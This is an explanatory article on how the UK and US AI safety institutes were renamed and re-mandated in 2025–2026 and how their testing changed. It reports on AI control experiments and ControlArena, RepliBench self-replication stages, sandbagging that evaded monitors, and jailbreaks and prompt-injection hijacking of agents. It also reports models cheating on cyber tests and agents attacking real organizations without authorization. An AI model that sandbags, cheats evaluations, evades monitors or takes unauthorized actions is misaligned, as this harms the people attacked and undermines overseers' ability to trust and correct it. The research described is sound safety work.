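# The 2025 renaming and re-mandating of the US and UK AI safety institutes

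## How the two institutes began and what they were for

Britain and the United States each run a government body that tests the most capable AI systems and studies their dangers. Both bodies began in November 2023 under the name AI Safety Institute. The British one (the UK institute) became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The American one (the US center) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. The two governments also changed each body's remit, the tasks and risks they assign to it.

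### Frontier models, evaluations and loss of control

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. In the UK institute's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) acknowledged that the term was contested and defined it as "the cutting edge of technological advancement in AI". Its definition also included narrow systems, built for a single task, if they could do great harm.

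President Biden's AI order of 30 October 2023, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14110* (2023), used a different term, "dual-use foundation model", and defined it at greater length. Such a model has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers it learns in training), works across many contexts, and performs well at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Biden gave three examples of these tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. As a stopgap, the order's reporting rules applied to any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

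An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards stop it from answering dangerous requests. DSIT said at the outset that an evaluation was not a pass/fail test and set no conditions for release.

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. Testing for it directly would mean causing it, so testers look for the abilities an AI system would need. DSIT named deceiving human operators, replicating autonomously, and adapting to human attempts to intervene. It added that testers might also track whether AI systems can help create more powerful ones, because progress could then become very fast. This process, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement, is usually called recursive self-improvement. The launch announcement, the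 UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, described loss of control as "the most unlikely but extreme risk".

In 2023 most tests of frontier models took place inside the companies that built them. DSIT objected that outsiders could not verify the results and that developers' safety research followed no common quality standard. The launch announcement said that AI developers should not be "marking their own homework". Some tests also require knowledge that governments keep secret, because a tester has to know what would work to judge whether a model's advice on a weapon is dangerous. Competition law and intellectual property concerns limited what firms could tell one another, so DSIT thought a public body might serve as a trusted go-between.

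### The founding of the two bodies

The UK institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and his Technology Secretary announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. The Taskforce recruited a research team inside government. Michelle Donelan, then Technology Secretary, told a House of Lords committee that Sunak had announced the Taskforce's successor on 26 October (Donelan, 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). The Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute on 2 November, the closing day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and the government published the institute's functions the same day. Ian Hogarth stayed on as chair, and the researchers moved to the institute.

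The institute took over the Taskforce's testing and research. DSIT gave its own policy staff the Taskforce's two other jobs, finding new uses for AI in public services and strengthening British AI capabilities, and so continued to promote AI. By the third progress report, early in 2024, UK AISI (the abbreviation the institute publishes under) had taken on 23 technical researchers and begun testing models before release.

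The U.S. Department of Commerce announced in the same week that NIST would set up an American institute, two days after Biden signed his order and while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was attending the British summit. The department's announcement, *At the Direction of President Biden ...* (2023), tied the institute to the duties the order had given the department. The institute remained small. Bloomberg Law's *Role of AI Safety Institute Uncertain After Trump Repeals EO* (2025) put its staff at about 30 in January 2025, in Washington and San Francisco.

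### Missions and risks

DSIT gave the UK institute the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from fast and unforeseen progress in AI. The Commerce Department wanted its institute "to lead the U.S. government's efforts on AI safety and trust", especially by evaluating the most advanced models. The US institute's first tasks were to help develop standards for safety, security and testing, to develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and to provide test environments for researchers.

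The American list of risks grew over the following year. In May 2024 the Commerce Department released a strategic vision for the US institute that covered risks to national security, public safety and individual rights, according to *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024) from the American National Standards Institute, a private standards organization. In November 2024 the institute became chair of a taskforce on security risks with the defense, energy, homeland security and health departments, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

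| Risk | UK institute, in DSIT's founding paper | US center, in the order and the statements of 2023 and 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons | Biological and chemical science, weapons acquisition | All of these |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes |
| Weak safeguards, insecure models | Yes | Guidelines for safety testing by developers |
| Persuasion and disinformation | Yes | Standards for authenticating AI-generated content |
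| Bias, discrimination, privacy, psychological harm | Yes | "Individual rights", in the 2024 vision |
| Loss of control | Yes, including AI that helps create stronger AI | Evasion of human control, in the order's definition of a dual-use model |
| Critical infrastructure, conventional military uses | Not listed separately | Yes, through the 2024 taskforce |

The British plan listed loss of control as one of four areas for early evaluations. The American side covered it indirectly, through Biden's definition and a rule that companies report any findings on a model's capacity for self-replication. The Commerce Department left loss of control out of the center's first tasks.

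Both institutes' remits included security before they were renamed. DSIT wrote in 2023 that safety and security were both in scope, and the American taskforce worked almost entirely on security. Societal harms, such as bias and misinformation, were another of the British institute's four areas. In the *Fortune* article *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, Meyer (2025) called these harms "a partial focus" of the original institute, which seems fair.

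Both governments also argued from the beginning that the institutes' work would help business grow. DSIT said that safer AI would "pave the way for increased adoption" in Britain, and the U.S. Department of Commerce based its 2024 vision on the principle that beneficial AI depends on safety.

### What they could not do, and what they stood on

Neither body could license a model, fine a company, compel access or stop a release. DSIT stated in the UK institute's founding paper that the institute was "not a regulator", would not designate any system as safe, and would hold no responsibility for release decisions. Its access to models also depended on companies' goodwill. The leading companies had pledged priority access to the Taskforce, and DSIT wrote that it would "seek" the same for the institute.

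The US center had no more power than that. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Congress had enacted no law setting up broad regulatory authority over AI as of June 2025. Biden's order used the Defense Production Act, a law on industry's role in national defense, to have the Commerce Secretary require companies to report their training plans, how they protected their models, and the results of their own safety tests. It did not require them to hand over models for testing. To test models, the center relied on voluntary agreements with companies, the first of which it signed in 2024. A later memorandum from Biden made the center the government's "primary" contact for such testing, according to Axios' *Congress pumps the brakes on AI policy work* (2025).

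Ministers set up the UK institute without an act of Parliament. Sunak announced it, and Donelan presented its functions to Parliament in a policy paper. Since no law defined its duties, ministers could change its purpose without agreement from anyone outside government. On its first anniversary, UK AISI gave its mission as "to equip governments with an empirical understanding of the safety of advanced AI systems". By June 2026, it had changed the wording mildly, replacing "safety" with "the risks posed by advanced AI", and was part of the Cabinet Office, the department at the center of British government.

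The AI safety section of Biden's executive order assigned work to the Commerce Secretary, acting through the director of NIST, but did not mention an institute. The Commerce Department created the US institute to carry out that work. *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute*, published by the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, called this "an agency-level administrative change" and warned that the institute's scope could shift, or the institute could disappear, just as easily. Congress provided $10 million in the 2024 budget to set up the institute, as the Insights Association's *NIST Launches AI Safety Institute* noted, but it passed no law authorizing it.

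NIST itself has a firmer legal basis than the center. Two acts of Congress, listed in NIST's *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions*, direct the agency to develop a framework for managing AI risks, to support standards for trustworthy AI, including tests for bias in training data, and to establish testbeds. But those duties belong to the agency, which could keep meeting them without the center.

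President Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and Bloomberg Law reported the next day that the center's future was in doubt. The repeal removed the presidential tasks that had prompted the department to create the center, but the department's own decision to create it still stood, and the department could change that decision on its own. The center kept operating, and at the end of February, Axios' sources said that its national security work was continuing and that no company had withdrawn.

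### The 2024 test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

On 19 November 2024 the two institutes published their findings on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the American company Anthropic had released four weeks earlier. This was the first time they had shared results from parallel testing done before a release, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). The scores are now out of date because newer models are much more capable, but the procedure shows what an evaluation involves.

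Both teams had the model for a limited period before release. Staff began with a practice set of tasks and read the results by hand, looking for faults in the set-up that might make the model seem weaker than it was (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They corrected the prompts and test environments, ran the full set of tests, then reviewed the results and wrote them up. For comparison, they ran some of the same tests on the previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview.

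In many tasks the model worked as an agent, taking a series of steps toward a goal. The testers' software sent it the task description, a list of tools and a record of everything it had done so far. The model wrote out some reasoning and proposed an action, which the software turned into a command and ran on an isolated virtual computer. The software then added the output to the record and repeated the process until the model finished or ran out of steps. The tools included a command line, a Python interpreter and, for hacking tasks, a program for reverse-engineering compiled software.

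NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* gives these headline scores:

| Test | Run by | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cybersecurity challenges | US center | 32.5% | 35% |
| "Apprentice"-level cybersecurity challenges | UK institute | 36% | 29% |
| Improving a machine-learning model (100% = best human improvement) | US center | 57% | 48% |
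| Software engineering tasks | UK institute | 66% | 64% |
| General reasoning tasks | UK institute | 47% | 35% |

Small differences between scores in such a table mean little. The testers calculated the standard error of each average as s/√N, where s is the standard deviation of the scores across tasks and N is the number of tasks. For a model that solves about a third of 40 challenges, the standard error is about seven percentage points, while the difference between 32.5% and 35% is a single challenge.

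The US center tested the model on biology with multiple-choice questions drawn from practical research. The model did significantly worse than human experts in nearly every category without tools, but it beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences when it could use bioinformatics software. The UK institute also ran biological tests but withheld the findings. Both found that known tricks, called jailbreaks, could get around the model's refusals. These worked in most of the American attempts and "routinely" in the British ones. NIST added that companies have other defenses against misuse, and that earlier research had found the same weakness in other models.

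The four areas tested did not include societal harms or loss of control, though the tasks on improving machine-learning models bear on recursive self-improvement. The testers also expected their results to understate what the model could do, because they spent far less on each task than a human worker would cost and because users would have longer to find better techniques. They warned readers not to take the report as a sign that the model was "safe or appropriate for release". Anthropic alone decided whether to release the model. It received the initial findings before the release, and the public read them afterward.

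Some proposals for an international treaty would give bodies like these the much heavier task of formally declaring that AI has crossed a risk threshold, after which the training of frontier models would have to stop. A government could lose growth or its technological lead if its own testing body made such a declaration, so it matters whether either body can speak out when its government doesn't want it to.

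## The British change of name and remit

The British institute was the first of the two to drop "safety" from its name. Peter Kyle, the Technology Secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. He belonged to the Labour government that had replaced Rishi Sunak's Conservatives in July 2024, and he did not need a vote in Parliament to make the change. Ministers gave slightly inconsistent explanations in four documents: a press release and Kyle's speech, both from the day of the announcement, and a letter to a select committee chair and a written statement to Parliament, both dated 24 February.

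### What ministers announced

The UK government said in its press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the new name reflected the institute's focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Ministers added a criminal misuse team, which would study crime with the Home office, Britain's interior ministry. Its early work would include AI-made images of child sexual abuse. The institute would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), part of the Ministry of Defence, to assess frontier AI. Ministers also narrowed the remit, saying the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

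Kyle said in the same release that the institute's work "won't change", and Ian Hogarth, still its chair, said that its focus "from the start has been on security". The release contained nothing on loss of control. A reader who had only the release could reasonably conclude that the institute had dropped the subject. Meyer drew that conclusion in a *Fortune* article first published on the evening of 13 February, American time.

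The speech contradicted that conclusion. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said that the institute's scientists "want to understand how AI could undermine human control". He said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and had to be avoided no matter what. He told companies that the testing was not a barrier to market access. He had also instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country. The government would share the results with allies, he said, but could not discuss them in public. The institute has since published some of these results. Its *Updates on AISI's work* lists a July 2026 assessment, made jointly with the US center, of the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

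Ten days after the speech, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons committee on science and technology. The press release had left open who would now deal with bias, and he named two programs in his own department. The Fairness Innovation Challenge supports work on solutions to bias and discrimination, and a program on AI assurance aims at safe adoption across the economy. Neither, as he described it, involved testing frontier models. He was vaguer about loss of control than he had been in Munich, citing the 2025 International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for the possibility of risks coming "from the models themselves".

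In his written statement on UK AISI, made to Parliament the same day, Kyle went further than "won't change" and said that the new name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". The 2023 founding plan does not support this. DSIT had listed "biased outputs and reasoning" and "systemic discrimination" among the subjects for early tests, and had suggested that the institute might build tools to search training data for bias. According to The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Sunak had said that the institute would explore "social harms like bias and misinformation" as well as the most extreme risks. Freedom of speech was not on DSIT's list, so ministers were ruling out work that the institute had never been assigned.

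Ministers seem to have dropped planned work on bias more than existing work. Judging by titles and summaries, none of the 25 posts in the institute's index from before the renaming is about bias. The first test results it published, in May 2024, covered cyber, chemical, biological and agent capabilities and the strength of safeguards. Meyer reported that the institute had invited grant applications on bias in AI systems for transport and emergency services. In April 2025, after the renaming, the institute announced 20 awards for what it called systemic safety.

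The institute's director also later described a change, writing in *Our 2025 year in review* that the institute had "shifted to a clearer, more focused remit", which the new name reflected (Beaumont, 2025). That fits badly with the minister's claim that nothing would change.

| Subject | Founding plan, 2023 | Ministers' documents, February 2025 | Published work, March 2025 to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
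| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Kept, with Dstl as a partner | Yes, with many details withheld |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Kept | Yes, especially in 2026 |
| Fraud, child abuse images, other crime | Cybercrime only | Added, with the Home Office | Criminal misuse team |
| Bias and discrimination | Yes | Dropped | No research strand |
| Freedom of speech | Not listed | Ruled out | None |
| Manipulation, psychological effects, democracy | Yes | Not mentioned | Human Influence team |
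| Privacy | Yes | Not mentioned | A joint exercise that included leaks of sensitive information |
| Loss of control | Yes | In the speech, absent from the press release | Three research strands |

### Paris, growth and the Anthropic agreement

Kyle spoke in Munich three days after the end of the AI Action Summit in Paris, a successor to the Bletchley Park summit. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* reports that 60 countries, including France, China and India, endorsed a declaration at the Paris summit in favor of "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI. Britain and the United States refused to sign. The British government objected that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided harder questions about security. Vice President JD Vance told the summit he had not come to talk about AI safety, and spoke about AI opportunity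 instead.

Meyer read the renaming as part of a British strategy of "falling into lockstep" with President Trump. *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (Rachovitsa, 2025) also describes Britain as aligning itself with new American priorities. The timing is consistent with this reading, but none of the four documents gives it as a reason. Britain also renamed its institute almost four months before the United States did, so Kyle was not copying an American decision, though he may still have had American priorities in mind.

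Kyle's stated motive was growth. In January the government had published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a plan to spread AI through the economy and public services. Kyle called the renaming a "logical next step" that would help "unleash AI and grow the economy". In Munich he rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" and argued that businesses would use AI only if they could trust it. DSIT had made much the same argument about adoption in 2023, but Kyle gave it far more prominence.

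The press release also announced an agreement that the government's new Sovereign AI unit had negotiated with Anthropic, the American company whose Claude model the institute had tested in 2024. The two sides would share insights on using AI in public services and look for scientific uses. The government wanted similar deals with other leading companies. Meyer noted that the agreement was not exclusive and that neither side disclosed financial terms. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company would keep working with the institute on evaluations.

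The government made Anthropic a partner in economic growth on the same day it redefined the remit of the institute that tests Anthropic's models. This is an obvious conflict of interest, though the institute's later work shows no sign that it treated the company leniently. In October 2026 the institute published an inquiry into why one of Anthropic's models had carried out an attack that nobody had authorized.

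### Loss-of-control research after the renaming

The institute began to expand its work on loss of control within four weeks of being renamed. The AI Security Institute's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, from 11 March 2025, advertised for researchers on its Control and Alignment teams "to counter loss of control". Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Control research looks for safeguards that would still work if alignment failed and a model tried to get around them. The institute had mostly measured risks until then, but now it also wanted to find and fund remedies.

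The AI Security Institute published its full plan, *Our Research Agenda*, on 6 May. Three of its eleven strands (Autonomous Systems, Control and Alignment) deal mainly with loss of control. The institute wrote that no known method reliably prevents a sufficiently capable AI system from getting around safeguards and causing harm. It also wrote that it had adjusted its program over time in response to changes in AI and to "government and international priorities".

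The Control team tests safeguards in simulations that copy an AI company's code and computer systems as closely as researchers can manage. The researchers give an AI agent a legitimate task and a hidden harmful one, such as stealing the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), running an unauthorized copy inside the company, or sabotaging safety research. Other AI systems monitor the agent and try to catch it. A red team, which plays the attacker, makes the agent as hard to catch as possible, because stopping a clumsy attacker is weak evidence that a safeguard works. In October 2025 the institute released ControlArena, its software for these experiments, as a library for other researchers.

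The Autonomous Systems strand measures the abilities an AI system would need to escape human control. One of its tests, RepliBench, divides self-replication into stages: obtaining a model's weights and computing power, copying the model onto new machines, and remaining on those machines. The AI Security Institute's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of RepliBench's 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models did well at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to copy themselves and keep their access. The tasks are simplified, and the institute cautioned that success on them does not mean a model could do the same in the real world.

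The institute also looked for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Sandbagging could make a dangerous model look harmless to a testing body. Researchers found that models could sandbag when told to, sometimes subtly enough to fool an automated monitor. To check whether models also sandbagged unprompted, the institute ran a monitor over more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests. It found no model reasoning about underperforming on purpose, although a few noticed that they were being tested and behaved differently. The institute acknowledged that its monitor might have missed some cases.

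Funding also grew. In July 2025 the UK government launched the Alignment Project, a fund led by the institute that offers researchers grants of up to £1 million and a share of up to £5 million in Amazon Web Services computing credits. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared the initial £15 million with the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder, had put into technical alignment and oversight the year before. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million for about 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That averages about £450,000 per project.

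Some of this money came from companies whose models the AI Security Institute tests. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, and Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were among the other backers. In February 2026 the government said that a second round would open that summer. But by August the institute had closed applications and wrote in *The Alignment Project* that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants.

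Judging by the titles and summaries in the institute's index of posts, about two of the 25 posts from before the renaming (8%) dealt with loss of control, compared with about 18 of the 72 posts (25%) from March 2025 to late October 2026. This measure is crude because it gives a funding notice the same weight as a year of research, and several posts could be classified either way. It also does not show how the institute divides its staff or its budget, which UK AISI puts at £66 million a year. Still, the count, the new teams and the grants all suggest that work on loss of control has grown, and the only sign of a cut is the missing second round of grants.

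Ministers' descriptions of the remit eventually came to match the institute's work. In October 2025 Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the government in the House of Lords, listed "risks from autonomous systems" among the subjects UK AISI covers, along with cyber, chemical and biological risks and criminal misuse.

### The cyber tests of 2026

Cyber testing also expanded, in line with the institute's new name. About nine of its 2026 posts concern hacking or defense against it, roughly as many as concern loss of control.

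For its hardest tests the institute builds cyber ranges, networks of computers that imitate a real target. An agent has to find a series of "flags", short pieces of text that mark the stages of an attack. In one range with nine flags, the models tested up to late 2025 found the easiest of the first three increasingly often but rarely found the other two of those three. By spring 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step attack simulations. The Trends Report had estimated that the length of cyber tasks a model could complete alone was doubling about every eight months. In May 2026 the institute reported that the doubling had sped up.

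The institute also tracked how far models with freely downloadable weights lagged behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. It estimated the gap at four to seven months in 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The gap matters for a security remit because anyone can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model.

These tests then began to produce evidence about loss of control. In July 2026 the institute reported finding models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In August it disclosed that agents in one of its tests had taken sustained action against real people and organizations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AI Security Institute, 2026) explains that staff had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, and that in a small number of runs the agents used it against real systems.

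The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests. With help from the National Cyber Security Centre, it tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designed them. It resumed most testing around the start of October. By then it had run simulations in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. These attacks reach a target through software it relies on. The inquiry of 23 October examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted such an attack in the August incident.

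The institute designed the original test to find out what a criminal could do with a model, but it also learned something about how a model might act without a criminal directing it. Security work can therefore lead to research on loss of control, even when ministers leave the subject out of a press release. It does not lead to research on bias in the same way, because a hacking test does not reveal unequal treatment of job applicants.

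### Narrowing, relabeling or a move toward defense

People have interpreted the renaming in three ways since February 2025, and the later work partly supports each. The evidence that it was a relabeling is strongest in the work on loss of control.

Kyle and Hogarth presented the new name as a description of what the institute had been doing all along. That description fits its work on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control well, except that the work grew. The word "security" may also have protected research on loss of control when "safety" had become politically awkward. Later events are consistent with this, but Kyle's documents contain no evidence that he intended it, and the work might have grown under the old name too.

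Critics thought the change narrowed the institute's remit. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies AI and society, was "deeply concerned" that the government had cut bias from the renamed institute's scope. He added in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* that Britain still needed to understand AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking organization, called the change a "disappointing downgrade" of ethics and worried that the government would leave decisions about training data to the largest internet platforms.

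They were right about bias, since the 2025 research agenda has no strand on it and no project to search training data for it. The record is mixed on Birtwistle's other subjects. The institute lists threats to jobs among the risks it wants to track, and ran a pilot study of AI and worker productivity with a government unit. But it wrote in the Trends Report that its work is better suited to societal effects closely tied to AI capabilities than to "diffuse economic or environmental effects".

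Rachovitsa, a human rights lawyer at the University of Nottingham, makes the most sweeping case. She argues that the institute now focuses only on security risks, and notes that it removed phrases such as "unequal outcomes" and "public accountability" from its public materials and replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience". These changes are telling because they go further than the new name required. But her conclusion about the institute's work is too strong. She writes that the research agenda seems to leave little room for societal resilience and human influence, yet these are two of its six areas of risk. A month after her article appeared, the institute titled a chapter of the Trends Report "Societal impacts".

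That chapter contains substantial research. In a survey of 2,028 people in Britain, a third had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year. An experiment on political questions found that chatbots and ordinary internet searches improved people's knowledge almost equally. Beaumont also lists a study of AI persuasion with more than 76,000 participants, published in *Science*, among the year's achievements. After the renaming, UK AISI set up a Societal Resilience team, citing chatbots that had influenced young people toward self-harm and AI agents that could destabilize financial services. The institute has dropped the question of whether AI systems treat some groups of people worse than others. That is a serious loss for the people affected, though smaller than the abandonment of social harms that critics feared.

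Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research organization, took the partnership with Dstl as a sign that the government was turning to the use of frontier AI in defense and national security. She welcomed the possibility that the British institute might study the dangers of such use, such as an adversary extracting sensitive data from a model. But she worried that superficial testing would give these systems "a clean chit before they are ready", and she wanted evaluation kept separate from industry partnerships.

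Some evidence supports this reading. Beaumont came to the institute from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and reported that the institute had run exercises with national security partners in 2025. The crime work with the Home Office accounts for only about three of 72 posts, including one on a method for testing how far models help with fraud. The work with Dstl is much harder to judge. Kyle had told Parliament's committee that the two bodies would assess what AI can do in science with both peaceful and military uses, but this is the only area of risk whose details the institute left out of its research agenda.

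## The American changes of name and remit

President Trump's administration rewrote the US center's remit in stages between January and July 2025. The center kept its testing work and its place in NIST, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped safety from its stated purpose and gave it duties in the competition with China. The center changed its name a second time in autumn 2026 but kept the same duties.

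### From the repeal to the new name

On 20 January 2025, Trump repealed Biden's executive order on AI, which left the US AI Safety Institute in place but without presidential instructions. Three days later he signed a replacement order that called for an AI action plan within 180 days.

The first sign of new instructions came in March, when Will Knight of Wired reported in *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias' From Powerful Models* (2025) that NIST had sent a revised agreement to members of the AI Safety Institute Consortium, the outside organizations that do research with the center. NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it wanted from members, and had added a request to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". It had also cut language encouraging work on discrimination by AI models based on race, gender, age or wealth,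 and on labeling AI-made content and tracing its origin.

Knight's account concerns the terms for outside partners, and the center's own staff may have had different instructions. But later events fit the account well. Lutnick's June list of the center's functions included neither discrimination nor content authentication. At the end of May 2026, NIST also removed "safety" from the consortium's name. The National (2026) reported that NIST wanted the name to reflect "newly expanded goals", including AI innovation and adoption.

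The center's new name almost kept the word "safety". On 27 May 2025 Lutnick told an awards ceremony what he thought people wanted from the center, according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*: "Has someone checked out this model? Is this a safe model?" He added that the government was not going to regulate AI. Two days later, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) cited two sources on the planned name. One had seen an early draft of the press release, which gave the center largely the same responsibilities as before. On 3 June Lutnick announced a name without "safety" in it. It is unclear why he dropped the word in those five days.

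### Lutnick's six functions

Lutnick presented the change as a release from government control. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The center had never regulated anyone, so his complaint fits the reporting rules in Biden's order better. He also designated the center as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and research on commercial AI, and listed six functions for it.

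Much of this continued policy under Biden, who had already made the center the government's main contact for testing companies' models. Lutnick kept that arrangement but described it as a service to the companies.

Lutnick told the center to write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry develop voluntary standards. The Commerce Department's 2023 version of this task covered safety, security and testing. The word "safety" appears in Lutnick's statement only as part of the center's old name.

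Lutnick also kept the center's main work of signing voluntary agreements with developers and testing their models for capabilities that could threaten national security. He limited the center to leading unclassified tests and told it to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". His examples omit nuclear weapons, which Biden's order had named, though his list of partners includes the Energy Department. The list carries over the members of the 2024 taskforce on security risks, except the health department, and adds the White House science office and the intelligence agencies.

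Two of the center's functions concern foreign AI, and its founding tasks included nothing like them. Lutnick told the center to compare American systems with those of adversaries, to follow the adoption of foreign systems, and to assess "the state of international AI competition". He also told it to look for security flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including backdoors, which are hidden ways to take control of a system or change its behavior. Assessing who is ahead is closer to economic intelligence than to ordinary security work such as searching for backdoors.

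The last function is the hardest to combine with testing. The center must represent American interests abroad, guard against what Lutnick called "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and help to ensure American "dominance" of international AI standards. If its testers found a danger in an American model that led the European Union to propose a new rule, the center would hold the best evidence for a rule that its own department might want it to oppose. A rule that addressed a proven danger might not count as "unnecessary", but the Commerce Department, which also promotes American exports, would decide that.

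Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favors AI safeguards, was more hopeful. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, called the change a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". That description fits the testing of national security risks but not the duties concerning foreign competition and foreign regulation, which were new.

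### Where loss of control went

Lutnick did not mention loss of control, self-replication or recursive self-improvement. The center had covered these subjects only indirectly, through provisions of Biden's order that lapsed in January, and Lutnick did not replace those provisions.

His phrase "such as" leaves room for other risks, though the word "demonstrable" makes loss of control harder to include. A tester can demonstrate that a model writes working attack code by having it write some on an isolated computer, but cannot safely demonstrate loss of control itself. On a strict reading, the center would therefore address that risk last. A looser reading would allow tests of the abilities involved, and has become easier to defend since the summer of 2026, when AI agents attacked real organizations during tests.

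Lutnick came closest to the subject when he asked for checks on "covert, malicious behavior", such as backdoors, but only in adversaries' systems. That excluded American models, and the description would poorly fit any model that learned in training to deceive its developers without anyone intending it.

The White House brought back a small part of the subject on 23 July 2025 in *America's AI Action Plan*, which Trump's January order had called for. The plan proposed a research program on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), AI control and resistance to attack. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds research for the Pentagon, would lead the program, with the center as a partner. The plan did not make the center responsible for measuring or reporting loss of control.

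In the plan, the White House also told the center to work with American developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, including nuclear and radiological weapons. The center was to study how closely Chinese models followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions and publish the results "as appropriate". The White House did not tell it to publish results on American models. NIST was told to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its framework for managing AI risks.

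The center has since approached loss of control through practical problems with its tests. Its research blog has covered AI agents that cheat on evaluations. According to NIST, the center published practices in autumn 2026 for handling incidents during AI training and evaluation. Like the British institute, it seems to have come to the problem through security work, though the British institute also has teams assigned to study loss of control.

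### The DeepSeek evaluation of September 2025

The center's first large published evaluation under its new name covered DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model had drawn worldwide attention in January 2025. NIST released *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* on 30 September. The center compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Some of the benchmarks were public, and others were private ones the center had built with universities and federal agencies.

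The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. The staff also found that one American model did about as well as DeepSeek's best and cost 35% less on average.

The security results were more striking. In a hijacking test, testers hide instructions in material that an AI agent will read while working for a user, then see whether the agent obeys them. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to obey as agents built on leading American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malware and stole login details. When the staff used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

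The center then tested models for political narratives and found that DeepSeek's repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The Trump administration had made censorship a subject of government testing, at least in Chinese models, whereas British ministers had ruled out work on freedom of speech seven months earlier.

Lutnick drew a broader conclusion than his staff had, saying in NIST's announcement that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The staff's results do support a warning about security. NIST's tone had also changed since its 2024 report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which included caveats about a similar weakness. The 2025 test did, however, include American models for comparison, and a change in tone can't explain the difference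 between 94% and 8%.

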